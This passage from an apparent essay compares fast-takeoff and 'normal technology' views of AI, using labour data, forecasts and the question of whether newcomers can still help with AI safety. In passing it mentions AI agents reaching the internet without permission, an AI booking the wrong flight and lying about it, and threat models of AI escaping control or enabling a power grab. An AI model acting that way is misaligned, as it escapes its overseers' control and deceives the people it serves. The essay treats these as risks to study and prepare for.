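The paper acknowledges that the gap shrinks after accounting for education, that some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT, and that the pattern is stronger in ADP's data than in national surveys. It describes its results as early indicators and does not claim to have measured the effect of AI. The best reason to think AI is part of the cause is the link to tasks that people hand over to it, since higher interest rates would not obviously produce that link. How much AI contributed is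 still unknown.

The gap has widened steadily but has not obviously accelerated. By the same measure, it was 15% in July 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT's release, and it grew by four percentage points over the next eleven months, slightly slower than its average pace until then. METR estimates that over much of the same period, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. If better AI is causing the gap, the newest models have not yet visibly affected it.

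French data show a similar decline in hiring but raise doubts about what it means. In October 2026 the Banque de France published *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that combined administrative hiring records with the bank's survey of AI use. The study covers permanent contracts between January 2019 and March 2026, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. The researchers rated exposure to AI by having a language model judge how well AI could perform the tasks in the French employment service's directory of occupations, taking into account expertise, physical presence and human contact.

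By March 2026, permanent hiring of people aged 21 to 29 had fallen by 28% since November 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI, compared with 7.5% in the least exposed. This amounts to about 75,000 fewer hires a year in the most exposed occupations. But young people also left their jobs less often. The number of permanent contracts that ended fell by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed.

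A firm that loses fewer people has fewer vacancies to fill, so part of the fall in hiring may reflect the fall in departures. The fall in hiring could also cause the fall in departures, if young employees stay because they see few openings elsewhere. In either case, the number of jobs changes much less than the number of hires. The Banque de France found no significant difference in total employment between firms that said they used AI intensively and other firms. This comparison is particularly useful because it uses firms' reported use of AI, whereas exposure ratings only estimate what AI could do.

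Canadian evidence gives even more reason to doubt that AI is reducing employment. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), a Statistics Canada study, compared occupations by their exposure to AI and by how much AI could complement their workers. Employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of exposure. A newer study by the agency found little sign that AI caused the drop in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026) reports that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

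There are some exceptions. Signal49 notes a large decline in hiring for jobs that involve a lot of coding. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed workers in highly exposed occupations have had more trouble finding work than those in less exposed ones. Both findings are roughly what one would expect if AI were affecting a few occupations first, but neither is enough to change the broader picture.

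Canada also shows that a fall in hiring without layoffs is weak evidence for or against AI as the cause. *The Weakest Link*, a study of the country's youth labour market, attributes more than 89% of the recent rise in youth unemployment to weak hiring. Firms that are nervous about trade disputes or weak demand also tend to stop recruiting before they dismiss anyone, which hurts first-time jobseekers most. The American pattern is informative about AI only because of its link to AI exposure, since a lack of layoffs alone would also fit an ordinary slowdown.

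If AI is responsible for some of the decline, firms are reducing their workforce by hiring less, which is one of the slowest ways to do it. A firm that lost 10% of its employees each year and replaced none of them would take between six and seven years to halve its staff. If it replaced half of those who left, it would take more than thirteen. As long as firms adjust through hiring, AI could transform the prospects of new graduates while total employment barely changes.

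Layoffs could change the present pace within months. A fast takeoff would not necessarily have caused mass unemployment by now. In *AI 2027*, hiring of new programmers nearly stops only in July 2027, about four months after OpenBrain has AI that writes code better than any person. The employment figures for 2026 show that firms have not yet found a way to do without many of their experienced workers, but these figures are much weaker evidence of what firms would do with AI that could replace those workers.

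### Blocking quickly and reorganising slowly

Medicine is one of the clearest cases of a slow response. In *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (September 2026), the drug company Insilico announced that the first patient in a Phase 3 trial had received rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it found with AI. Phase 3 is the large test that usually comes before a company applies for approval. Insilico calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well, which means 2029 or 2030.

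But institutions are responsible for only some of that time. Lung scarring develops over months and years, so doctors have to wait to see whether a drug slows it. A regulator could read the application faster, and a hospital network with shared records could recruit patients sooner, but neither would shorten this wait. A better AI might shorten it by finding an early sign in the blood that reliably predicts the outcome, though regulators would need evidence that the sign could be trusted, which would also take time to gather.

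Governments have moved much faster when they wanted to stop something. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on what companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework for companies to give the government early access to their models, and had disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

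The Commerce Department could act so quickly because Congress had passed the export-control laws long before and only one company had to obey. Building a settled procedure has taken much longer. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its AI testing framework (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, November 2026), so companies have little information about what their next models must pass.

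School systems have responded similarly. Education Week reports in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (September 2026) that New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest school districts in the United States, announced bans on student use of generative AI that month. New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students. A district can announce a ban in a day, but to teach well with AI it would have to change homework and exams, retrain thousands of teachers and find out which uses help children learn. Enforcing a ban is also harder than announcing it, since students can use a chatbot on their phones at home.

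These cases suggest that institutions can block or restrict a technology quickly but are slow to reorganise around it. Someone with enough authority can impose a block on a target that will comply, without knowing the best use of the technology. Reorganisation requires many people to change what they do at the same time, often before anyone knows which arrangement works, as factory owners found when they first installed electric motors. Similarly, an employer can forbid a chatbot with one email, but redesigning a department around AI takes far longer. Some Canadian workers who don't use AI give their organisation's policies as a reason.

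Institutions can reorganise quickly in an emergency, at least roughly and for a while. In the spring of 2020, schools and offices moved online within weeks. Blocks can also be slow to arrive, because someone has to decide to impose them. The two school districts announced their bans almost four years after ChatGPT's release. Restrictions that require legislation, such as the state AI laws, also need legislators to agree on them first.

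Quick restrictions mostly support Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because they show that institutions can still take AI out of use. They also make AI's spread less predictable than the history of electricity would suggest, since a government can interrupt adoption overnight and allow it again three weeks later. The events of June also fit *AI 2027* fairly well, since it predicted that only the White House could stop a leading AI company, and the executive branch did the stopping.

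A quick block is least useful against the main danger in *AI 2027*, a fast takeoff, because that would begin with a developer's internal work. The developer could still use a model withdrawn from customers to build the next one. To restrict that work, a government would have to know what the company's unreleased systems can do and how much of the research they are doing. It would need technically trained inspectors, reporting rules for companies and legal access to their records. Creating those is itself a reorganisation, and a government that waits for an emergency before starting may have only months to finish it.

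## Where the two pictures agree and what would tell them apart

In July 2025 Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Sayash Kapoor attended a two-day workshop whose participants looked for strong disagreements about the next few years of AI and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who also attended, then drafted the joint essay that Asterisk published in November 2025.

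Much of the agreement depends on the definition of "strong AGI". The two teams use the term for AI that can learn, adapt, work on its own and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and so can do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. Both accept that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI would not be normal if companies developed and deployed it within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor add that their view would then have failed or stopped being useful. The teams disagree about how likely companies are to develop and deploy strong AGI that soon.

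Both teams also think AI may outscore experts on nearly all of today's benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Yet none of the authors would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website as reliably as a human travel agent, who might choose an inconvenient departure time but wouldn't book London by accident and then lie about it. Since both teams allow for these outcomes, either outcome would do little to settle the argument.

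Their agreement about timing lasted about a year. In the essay, everyone thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave median dates of 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively. By November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) put the chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

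The deeper dispute is about how to reach strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor think it depends on a system's environment as well as its design, so a company could not build it in the laboratory alone. The system would also have to learn from use in the real world, which would limit the pace. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. *AI 2027* predicts that automated AI research will lead to strong AGI much sooner.

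The wider debate is similar. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. Optimists and pessimists about existential risk disagreed mostly about forecasts and causes, and rarely about present facts. Podcast guests are hardly a representative sample, but the finding is mildly encouraging because evidence can eventually settle a dispute about causes.

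### Policies that both teams accept

Both teams support more research on alignment, which means getting AI to behave as people intend. They expect AI on its current path to keep misbehaving, often in ways that tests miss, so they would treat every system as possibly misaligned. They would not let today's AI control data centres, nuclear weapons, companies or government decisions on its own.

Both teams want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to examine models during and after training, and the law to protect employees who report problems. They want governments to hire people who understand the industry and to watch for any company that is rapidly improving its AI in secret. They also favour the spread of useful AI products, partly because defenders learn from using them.

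They differ on how long such controls would keep working. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect every control other than alignment to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to remain a large part of human work. The *AI 2027* team's top priority is now to slow AI development, and nothing on the joint list would do that.

### Resilience or limits on the pace of development

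Narayanan and Kapoor's main advice is resilience. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they describe it as the ability to respond quickly to unforeseen effects, rather than to predict or prevent every harm. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so society needs defences that work even when an attacker has such a model.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) want institutions to change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they use clinical trials as an example. Sceptics rightly say that trials would delay new drugs even if AI discovered them faster, but often go no further. Kapoor and his co-authors ask whether computer simulation could replace some of the testing, and how regulators would have to change to allow it. They grant that slowing AI down can provide valuable time, but criticise people who make it their main defence.

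The other team would limit the pace of development. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted.

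In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest that the United States could start alone by controlling when its companies may develop AI above a given level of capability. They argue that this would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy or steal. That is plausible only to the extent that Chinese progress depends on copying.

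In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies made a more modest proposal. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development, but did not ask for the slowdown itself.

Relying on resilience alone would do the most harm in a fast takeoff, because a government that had focused on adaptation would not be ready to restrict a developer's internal work.

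In a slow world, limiting development would make people wait longer for better models and give governments powers they might misuse. But the slow view implies that the wait would do limited damage, since firms have barely begun to reorganise around today's models. A pause of a year or two at the frontier would delay few of the benefits, although firms would also wait longer for the reliability they need. A limit that applied only to very advanced AI would do even less harm until someone could build such AI, but a badly drawn limit that restricted ordinary systems would do much more.

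Individuals face a version of the same choice. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan describes people in Silicon Valley who are trying to get rich before their skills become worthless. He argues that if AI amplifies human work instead, they will have missed the best time in history to build those skills. He does not discuss the opposite mistake, spending those years learning to do things that AI can soon do for almost nothing.

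The philosopher Dan Williams doubts that a fast takeoff will happen but thinks the possibility should weigh heavily on public decisions. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) says he knows of no decisive argument against it. This is a good reason to develop the tools for a slowdown now, even for someone who doubts they will be needed. Developing inspection and verification methods would cost far less than a pause.

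### What to watch for

In their joint essay, the two teams said they were working on measures that would distinguish in advance between the futures they predict. The table suggests some. The two pictures lead to different expectations about these measures, which makes them more useful than benchmark records or embarrassing failures.

| Kind of evidence | What to watch | For a fast takeoff, against slow change | For slow change, against a fast takeoff |
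|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Pace of research at leading AI companies | Keeps rising even when the supply of chips does not grow faster | Levels off, or rises only as fast as spending on chips |
| Capability | Length of real tasks that AI completes at work | Grows as fast as on benchmarks | Falls further and further behind benchmarks |
| Capability | Open-ended research by AI agents | Experts accept the results as good science | Experts keep rejecting them as test scores rise |
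| Diffusion | Time firms need to reorganise around a new model | Shrinks sharply as AI does more of the work | Stays at several years, even with much better models |
| Diffusion | Experienced workers in exposed jobs | Firms replace many of them within a year or two | Firms mostly adjust by hiring fewer beginners |
| Diffusion | Output per worker where new firms can start freely | Jumps, beginning with industries such as software | Rises gradually even there |

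The capability rows mostly test whether a takeoff will happen, and the diffusion rows test how soon it would affect the rest of the economy. If AI research accelerated dramatically while hospitals and law firms changed little, *AI 2027* would be right about the research, but Narayanan and Kapoor would be right about most of the economy, at least for a while.

If companies had AI that could do nearly any office job and still took years to use it, that would be much stronger evidence against a fast takeoff than today's slow adoption is.

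*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) already gives some evidence on the length of real tasks. It compares estimates of how long the tasks that AI completes 80% of the time would take a person. Estimates extrapolated from METR's tests are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for work inside the company and 41 times as long as Google's. The *AI 2027* scenario implied tasks more than 100 times as long as either company's figure.

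A gap of that size may not matter much if both lengths grow equally fast. If they double every four months, a 33-fold gap is a delay of about 20 months. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, so the gap is widening. A widening gap is a more serious problem for the fast view, though four months is a short period.

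The *AI 2027* team has its own doubts about task length. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) points out that nobody knows how long a task AI must handle before a company could do without human programmers. The team now prefers to track how much AI speeds up those programmers, and estimates how quickly the speed-up above normal doubles. Going from 1.5 times normal speed to twice normal speed is one doubling, and going from there to three times is another. The team also uses AI companies' revenue, which has the advantage of depending on what customers will pay for.

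### An illustrative calculation

Bayes' rule shows how far an observation should move someone's beliefs. The odds are the probability of one picture divided by the probability of the other:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the observation under fast takeoff ÷ its probability under slow change)

The probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose one of the two pictures is right, and someone who considers them equally likely learns that the pace of AI research has doubled at a leading company, roughly what METR estimated for Anthropic. If the chance of seeing this is 80% under fast takeoff and 40% under slow change, the odds become two to one, and belief in fast takeoff rises from 50% to 67%.

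The same person then sees flat productivity statistics. If such statistics have a probability of 0.7 under fast takeoff and 0.9 under slow change, the odds of fast takeoff fall to about 1.56 to one, or 61%. The statistics have little effect because both pictures make them likely.

| Version of the example | Belief after the doubling | Belief after flat productivity |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 67% | 61% |
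| Starting at 10% instead of 50% | 18% | 15% |
| Doubling has a 0.7 chance under slow change | 53% | 47% |

Someone who shares Williams's view that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence would start well below 50%, and could accept both observations and still think a fast takeoff unlikely. Someone who expects AI's benefits for research to level off soon might choose the last row.

How far a result should shift someone between the two pictures depends only on the ratio of its probabilities under each. Lifland and colleagues' most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7 times by November 2026. They think METR's report implies a speedup of that size. If the chance was 4% under fast takeoff and 1% under slow change, the report should still move someone from 50% to 80% confidence in fast takeoff.

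The calculation also assumes that the observations are independent within each picture. Monthly reports of flat productivity violate this assumption, so twelve of them should not count as twelve separate pieces of evidence.

### Could either side explain away any result?

Narayanan and Kapoor are more vulnerable to this charge. They write in their guide that the core of their thesis is its account of how capability leads to social effects, not any particular effect. They call this a very weak claim and acknowledge that many readers find it almost tautological. Neither rapid progress on benchmarks nor a sudden social change that nobody predicted counts against such a claim.

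Their best reply is that they have said strong AGI within a decade would prove them wrong. But a government that waited for that result would be too late to prepare. Their own tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended research could give earlier warning. Experts rejected the agents' first papers, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests regularly with better models. If experts began to accept the papers, Narayanan and Kapoor would have good reason to become less confident.

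When *AI 2027* was published, the median forecasts of Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen for strong AGI were 2028, 2031 and 2031. Within months all three had moved later, and in 2026 they moved earlier again. The charge against the forecasters is that they can always move the date. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reply that they had promised to revise in both directions, and they give their reasons. Kokotajlo, for example, now estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months rather than every 5.5. After METR's November report, the team admitted that its model had been wrong and listed possible causes.

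Forecasters should revise their dates when they get new evidence, but these revisions don't test the underlying theory. The team still believes that automated research will lead to superintelligence and has changed only when it expects this to happen. Its latest forecast can be tested fairly soon, because Lifland and his co-authors all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. They define this milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. If 2028 ends without one, their account of AI research will look much weaker. It would be even more damaging to their theory of takeoff if one arrived and progress did not speed up much further.

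They make an exception for a substantial deliberate slowdown. This is reasonable, since they are campaigning for one, but people could argue about whether a short delay counts.

### What a panel of forecasters expects

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that included AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). The survey's milestone for AGI is a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, judged against how well people did them in 2025, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

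The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Experts put a quarter of the probability before 2039 and another quarter after 2065.

The assumption makes the dates look earlier than they are. Multiplying the experts' 80% by the 50% chance of arrival by 2050 gives an overall chance of about 40%. By the same rough method, the overall chance would not reach 50% until the late 2050s.

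The panel also rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Experts gave a 35% chance that AI would matter about as much as electricity, the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor favour. They gave another 35% to the two higher levels combined, which include agriculture and the rise of humans.

These forecasts may be too cautious. In 2022 a group of superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it achieved one in July 2025. Todd (2026) scored predictions about the previous 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. The panel also made its forecasts before the autumn's mathematical proofs and METR's assessment of Anthropic.

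But someone who forecasts AI capability well may still forecast social change badly. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a forecast of AI up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions eerily accurate but say its predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo has conceded. The panel's milestone is mainly about capability and cost, so even if its date is correct, we still won't know how quickly employers would use the system.

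### Danger without an intelligence explosion

The economist Noah Smith thinks the safety debate may be focused on the wrong question, because serious risk from AI does not depend on an intelligence explosion. In November 2026 he complained that almost every discussion he heard in San Francisco was about whether AI would soon improve itself explosively and whether to slow it down first. Earlier that year he wrote on his blog, Noahpinion, that the explosion had already begun but daily life had changed little.

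Cyberattacks show why he may be right. One contributor to *Pacing the Frontier* reports that AI agents can already find and exploit weaknesses in real software. An attacker with such an agent could do great damage even if AI never improved again, and the damage would be the same whether the agent had taken one year or ten to build. Repairing vulnerable software is therefore worthwhile in both pictures.

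Speed still affects how much defenders can do. If dangerous abilities appear one at a time over a decade, software companies have time to fix the weaknesses each new model finds before a stronger one arrives. In a fast takeoff, they might have only weeks between models, and some dangers, such as an AI escaping human control, might appear before anyone has practised dealing with a weaker version.

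## What it can mean to say it is too late to join

Saying it is too late to start working on AI can mean at least five things: that nothing can now change the outcome, that the decisive moment will come before a newcomer is ready, that the field already has enough people, that outsiders cannot get the jobs, or that AI will soon do the work itself. Some people conclude that it is too late because a fast takeoff would leave little time to prepare. Evidence for one of the five claims is often not evidence for the others, and they call for different responses.

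### Nothing can change the outcome

Saying it is too late can mean that no choice still open to governments, companies or voters would change the chances of a good or bad outcome. Hardly anyone claims this outright. One of the closest statements is a reader's comment on *The date of AI Takeover*, a post Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2020. The reader suggested that if nobody can align AI, the point of no return was 1837, when Charles Babbage described a mechanical computer. The comment is partly a joke, and its conclusion depends on the assumption that nobody can align AI.

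Jack Clark of Anthropic sometimes sounds as if he agrees. His October 2026 lecture at the annual meeting of the International Monetary Fund was called "Inside the Event Horizon", after the boundary of a black hole, past which nothing can return. In *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) says it is evident that the world is in the early stages of the singularity, an old term for the point at which machine intelligence makes the future impossible to foresee. But his lecture was mostly about how people can share AI's benefits if they show foresight and restraint, which would be pointless advice if nothing could change. He seems to think that very powerful AI is certain to arrive but that its consequences are still undecided.

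Governments and companies are also still making large decisions. The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI has paused training of its most capable models since an incident in which about 1,200 of its agents reached the internet without permission. The pause may prove too short to matter, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that events are beyond anyone's control.

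### The decisive moment comes too soon

Saying it is too late to join can mean that the decisive moment will come before a person has had time to become useful. This can therefore be true of a first-year undergraduate but false of an experienced lawyer.

In *Is the time crunch for AI Safety Movement Building now?*, Leong (2022) considered someone who starts a local group to recruit AI safety researchers. The organiser takes two years to develop good activities and two more to expand them, then runs the group for five. Members need five years to become capable researchers and spend another five doing research, for a total of 19 years. Leong concluded that people should start recruiting sooner. Thomas Woodside replied that if AGI was five years away, recruiting undergraduates would not matter at all, but he made an exception for talking to policymakers, technology executives and established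 researchers.

The 19-year figure is a little misleading because it covers the time until the last recruits finish their research. The first recruits could be doing useful work after about five years. Another reader doubted it would take even that long, since many of today's leading safety researchers seemed to produce good work almost at once or within about a year. But those are the people who succeeded, and an average recruit may need much longer.

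### Enough people, or closed doors

A field has enough people when one more capable person would add almost nothing. The philosopher Peter Singer once said that practical ethics, his own subject, was almost new when he was in his twenties, but that so many good people now work in it that he might choose to be a campaigner instead. A contributor to an online discussion of AI careers thought that research on AI governance had reached the same stage, with thousands of papers that mostly repeat one another. The contributor recommended protest instead, so the claim applied only to one kind of work.

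There is some evidence that it is not too late to join. In *Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice* (Qureshi, 2026), Todd, co-founder of the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, said that METR had about 30 potentially valuable projects but enough staff for only one or two a quarter. At that rate, the list would take about four to seven and a half years. He also said that organisations his group had surveyed were short of managers, accountants, recruiters and people who can explain AI to the public. Todd is hardly neutral, since he was promoting a book about careers and his organisation exists to steer people into such jobs, but a list of projects without staff is still better evidence than general encouragement.

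One meaning of "too late to join" is that capable outsiders cannot reach any position from which they could make a difference. This can be true even when a field badly needs people, because its managers may have no time to train anyone or may trust only people they already know. Several people in AI safety told a public-health worker with more than twenty years' experience that former government employees are too rigid and rule-bound to fit in. *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* is a web designer's account of the difficulties of trying to enter the field without a specialist skill. The designer, who became alarmed after watching a video about *AI 2027*, began by volunteering for AI safety organisations.

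These accounts show that getting paid work can be hard, but they don't show how often capable people fail to get it. They also concern jobs in a small professional field. A nurse who helps a hospital decide how to use AI, or a civil servant who drafts rules for buying it, influences the technology without joining that field.

A fast takeoff could make it even harder for newcomers to gain influence where it matters most. In the September 2026 paper *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Alan Chan of GovAI and 21 co-authors point out that companies use their best systems internally first, so AI could take over much of their research without outsiders noticing. Even a very able person without access to the companies would then have little to work with.

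### AI will do the work itself

Jad Tarifi, who founded Google's first generative-AI team, warned students against starting a doctorate in AI. According to Fortune, he said in 2025 that AI "is going to be gone by the time you finish a PhD", and that even applying it to robots would be solved by then. Tarifi was talking about careers and salaries, but his reasoning could also apply to people who want to make AI safer. If machines will soon do safety research better than any graduate, years spent learning to do it may be wasted.

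AI is already good at part of this work. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that its automated researchers had reduced ten measurable failures in small models, using methods that beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers. The task was unusually easy to hand over because an objective test measured whether each fix worked, but no such test can determine how much risk a parliament should accept.

Newcomers would be unnecessary only if AI did all the useful work and people in authority acted on the results, both before the important decisions were made. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that people cannot leave every problem to future AI, because some problems will arise before AI can solve them and some opportunities will close early. For example, they worry that whoever controls superintelligence could use it to seize power. Rules to prevent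 that have to exist before superintelligence does, so people cannot rely on it to write them.

This is a good reply to anyone who plans to wait, but it does not justify every kind of training. A student who spends four years learning to run experiments may still be too late for that job if AI can run them after two years.

### A window that is closing

Chan and his co-authors end their paper by warning that "once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close." Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop the methods behind modern AI, are among the authors. So are Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Stan notes that they wrote in a personal capacity.

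The warning is a call to act. It describes what may happen after an intelligence explosion begins, and Chan and his co-authors say that AI has not yet reached the threshold for one. They reason that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to build, so governments that wait for extremely advanced AI before building them will be too late.

Many of their proposals would also create work for people who are not yet in the field, since a government that adopted even half of them would have to hire a lot of people. They suggest that independent auditors could work inside AI companies, with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a model. They also want tools for checking whether countries keep to AI agreements, emergency plans for a sudden loss of jobs or of control over AI, and war games that simulate an intelligence explosion.

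Others also describe a closing window. CFG's *The closing window for AI governance* argues that regulatory processes that take years do not suit a technology that changes this fast. Qureshi writes that the window for influencing the future could be closing fast, and gives this as a reason to think carefully about one's career.

The phrase loses some of its meaning as people repeat it. The headline in Olson (2026), *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, includes the condition. Stan's headline omits it, so someone who reads only that headline could think time has nearly run out already. Whether people who hear such warnings start work or give up is a separate, empirical question.

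The table sets the closing-window claim beside the other five by asking what a newcomer should do if each were true.

| Claim | Sensible response if it is true |
|---|---|
| Nothing can change the outcome | Stop trying to influence it |
| The decisive moment comes before a newcomer is ready | Train for less time, or use skills one already has |
| The field has enough people | Look for work that few people are doing |
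| Outsiders cannot get the posts | Work from outside, or help someone who is inside |
| AI will soon do the work itself | Choose work that people cannot hand over |
| A window is closing | Start now |

The claim that nothing can change the outcome is the only version of "too late" that gives everyone a reason to give up, and it has the least support.

### From a fast takeoff to "too late"

Someone who concludes from a fast takeoff that it is too late has to believe all of the following:

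1. AI will do most AI research within a few years.
2. Progress will then accelerate until years of it fit into months.
3. People will lose their influence over the outcome before or during that acceleration.
4. A newcomer cannot do anything useful in the time that is left.
5. If a newcomer could do a little, it would be too little to be worth the effort.

The best-supported belief is that AI will take over the research. Chan and his co-authors mention tentative extrapolations in which, by the middle of 2028, AI can complete research projects that take people months. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, also finds empirical support for rapid progress towards automated research, but it considers the resulting acceleration much less well understood.

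Chan and his co-authors calculate how long that acceleration might take, assuming that AI does all the research and that neither chips nor data run short. Better software now doubles training efficiency about every 4.5 months. If the returns to research match the average of published estimates, each later doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or roughly 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today. They warn that the estimated returns may be too high because they come from a period when computing power was growing quickly.

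Suppose AI could do all the research by the middle of 2028, an assumption that favors the fast view. On this calculation, progress would be ten times as fast by about the end of 2029, three years from now. That is alarmingly little time for a legislature, but enough for many people to learn a job and do it for a while.

Kokotajlo argued in *The date of AI Takeover* that the useful time could be shorter. He said people should plan around the day they lose most of their ability to reduce the risk, which could come years before an AI controls anything. He gave three examples of how this could happen. A company might build a superhuman AI and keep it contained, but its competitors might be about to release their own, with no time left to persuade them of the danger. Weaker AI systems might become so profitable that nobody could win a political fight to slow them down. Or AI might become so good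 at persuasion that politics becomes too divided for governments to take the risk seriously.

Kokotajlo's argument is important because it implies that people should not be reassured if superintelligence is far off. It also applies if takeoff is slow. Profits could make AI politically impossible to restrict over twenty years, and propaganda could ruin public debate without an intelligence explosion.

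One reader objected that a point of no return exists only relative to what people are able to do, just as the last moment to catch a falling ball depends on the strength of the net. Kokotajlo accepted this, and it considerably weakens the case for "too late", because newcomers can increase what people are able to do. If engineers build a reliable way to check what a data centre is doing, for instance, two governments could reach an agreement at a stage when they otherwise couldn't have trusted each other. The deadline for acting therefore depends partly on how many people have been working on the problem.

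The same reader thought that influence declines gradually and that most of it had probably gone already. Kokotajlo replied that he was using the influence people have now as his baseline. People may regret the opportunities they missed in 2015, but missing them does not reduce the value of the ones that remain.

In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox published for 80,000 Hours in 2026, Kokotajlo discussed a choice about slowing AI that an American president might face in 2028 or 2029. His suggestions included building devices that verify how chips are used, limiting the share of computing power that companies spend on research, and protecting whistleblowers. Kokotajlo has some of the shortest AI timelines of any well-known researcher, so his example shows that a person can expect a fast takeoff and still think newcomers can be useful.

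How quickly newcomers can be useful depends on the work. Todd told Qureshi that people without a background in AI can often move into policy, communications or operations within a couple of months. Doing the job well is harder, and it may take a year before a new policy adviser changes anyone's mind. But people who change fields bring skills with them. An engineer who has designed chips for ten years can apply that experience to verification devices.

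Saying it is too late to join can also mean that a short contribution is not worth making. The usual reply is that a year's work may count for more when few years remain. If AI transforms the world in two years rather than twenty, governments will be less prepared and fewer people will be working on the problem, so each person will have more to do that nobody else will. Konstantin Pilz made this point in reply to Leong in 2022.

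The reply has a limit, because a year counts for more only if the person can finish something in the time available. Two years are enough to draft a reporting rule or test a monitoring system, but if a treaty takes ten years to negotiate, the first two years of work may achieve nothing on their own.

### How slow change can shut people out

Even slow change, which seems to give newcomers plenty of time, can support the claim that it is too late to join. If the pace depends on institutions, the people who run them have the most influence. In the full interview that 80,000 Hours published, Todd guessed that someone who had spent ten years rising through government might be able to help 10 or even 100 times as much as a new graduate. He offered this as a reason for young people to be patient, but if he is right, it also means that newcomers start far behind insiders.

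Todd also recalled that his organisation urged people around 2015 or 2016 to work on AI, and said that those who did are now often in senior positions at safety organisations. In a slow world, they could keep those positions for decades, deciding whom to hire, which research to fund and which officials to advise. Someone who joins in 2026 might spend years carrying out other people's plans. If the early choices also became too hard to reverse, a later promotion would give the newcomer little power to change them.

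A fast transition can make it easier for outsiders to catch up. When the subject changes completely every year, ten years of experience is worth less, and someone who has studied the newest problem for six months may know as much about it as anyone.

Without lock-in, though, slow change shuts newcomers out only for a time, because insiders retire and governments change. A graduate who is powerless in 2026 could be an official with ten years' experience in 2036, and if the slow view is right, many of the important decisions will still be ahead. On that view, being shut out now is mainly a reason to choose an institution early and stay in it.

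### How long should a newcomer train?

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how uncertainty about timing affects the decision. Suppose the decisive moment comes in two, five or twenty years, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. One newcomer trains for two years before doing anything useful, and another trains for six months. Each then works until the decisive moment.

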